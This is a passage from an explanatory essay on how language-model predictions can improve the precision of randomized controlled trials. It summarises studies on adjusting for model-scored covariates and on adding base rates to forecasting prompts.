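A trial of 4,000 students would get a weight of 0.87, so the forecast would matter much less. This approach assumes that forecasts are right on average, and an optimistic forecast would still raise the combined estimate.

Other methods avoid this problem by using AI to predict each participant's outcome instead of the treatment effect. One group in a trial may by chance contain more people who would have done well anyway, and good predictions let researchers adjust for the imbalance. Researchers still estimate the treatment effect by comparing the two groups.

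*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) applies this to a trial that made some scientific papers free to read and counted citations. GPT-4o mini compared pairs of papers and predicted which would be cited more. In other comparisons, it judged qualities such as creativity. Each paper's score was the number of times the model chose it. In one setting, adjusting for the scores improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more papers, which would cut the standard error by about 18%.

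The comparisons were necessary because direct predictions were too similar to one another. When Lowe and colleagues asked the model whether each defendant in a court study would be arrested again, it predicted that none would. Most of the improvement in precision came from turning text, such as the papers' abstracts, into numbers. A trial that records only age and test scores may therefore gain less precision.

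*Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (Ruan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives more weight to AI predictions for the kinds of participants whose outcomes the AI predicts more accurately. Ruan and colleagues prove that the estimated effect approaches the true one as the sample grows, even if the predictions are biased. In simulations based on a trial of apps for depression, the method gave more precise estimates than standard methods. In the trial itself, it detected an effect among Hispanic women that the other methods missed, although a result for one subgroup needs confirmation.

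### Base rates in the prompt

A simpler approach is to give the model the trial record and let it correct its own forecast. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested a similar idea on general forecasting questions. Prompting models to start from the base rate, or how often such events usually happen, lowered the squared error of their probability forecasts by 0.016, where always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25. The improvement was not statistically significant in one of the three analyses. Prompting models to consider several reference classes had no clear effect, and prompting them to use Bayesian reasoning made the forecasts worse.

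There is less evidence on treatment effects. Asking models to consider similar studies did not consistently help in Vivalt's test, but the prompt didn't supply those studies' results. The forecasts made after a failed pilot in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* show that people don't always use such results well.

No published study appears to have given models the average and spread of a reference class and then scored their forecasts of treatment effects. Researchers could easily test this by including those figures in half of the prompts and comparing the errors. Anyone who adds base rates to a prompt needs to measure the model's errors again with that prompt, because the old weight may shrink a forecast that the model has already shrunk. Correcting the forecast outside the prompt at least lets an official see how much of the final figure comes from past programs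 and how much from the model.
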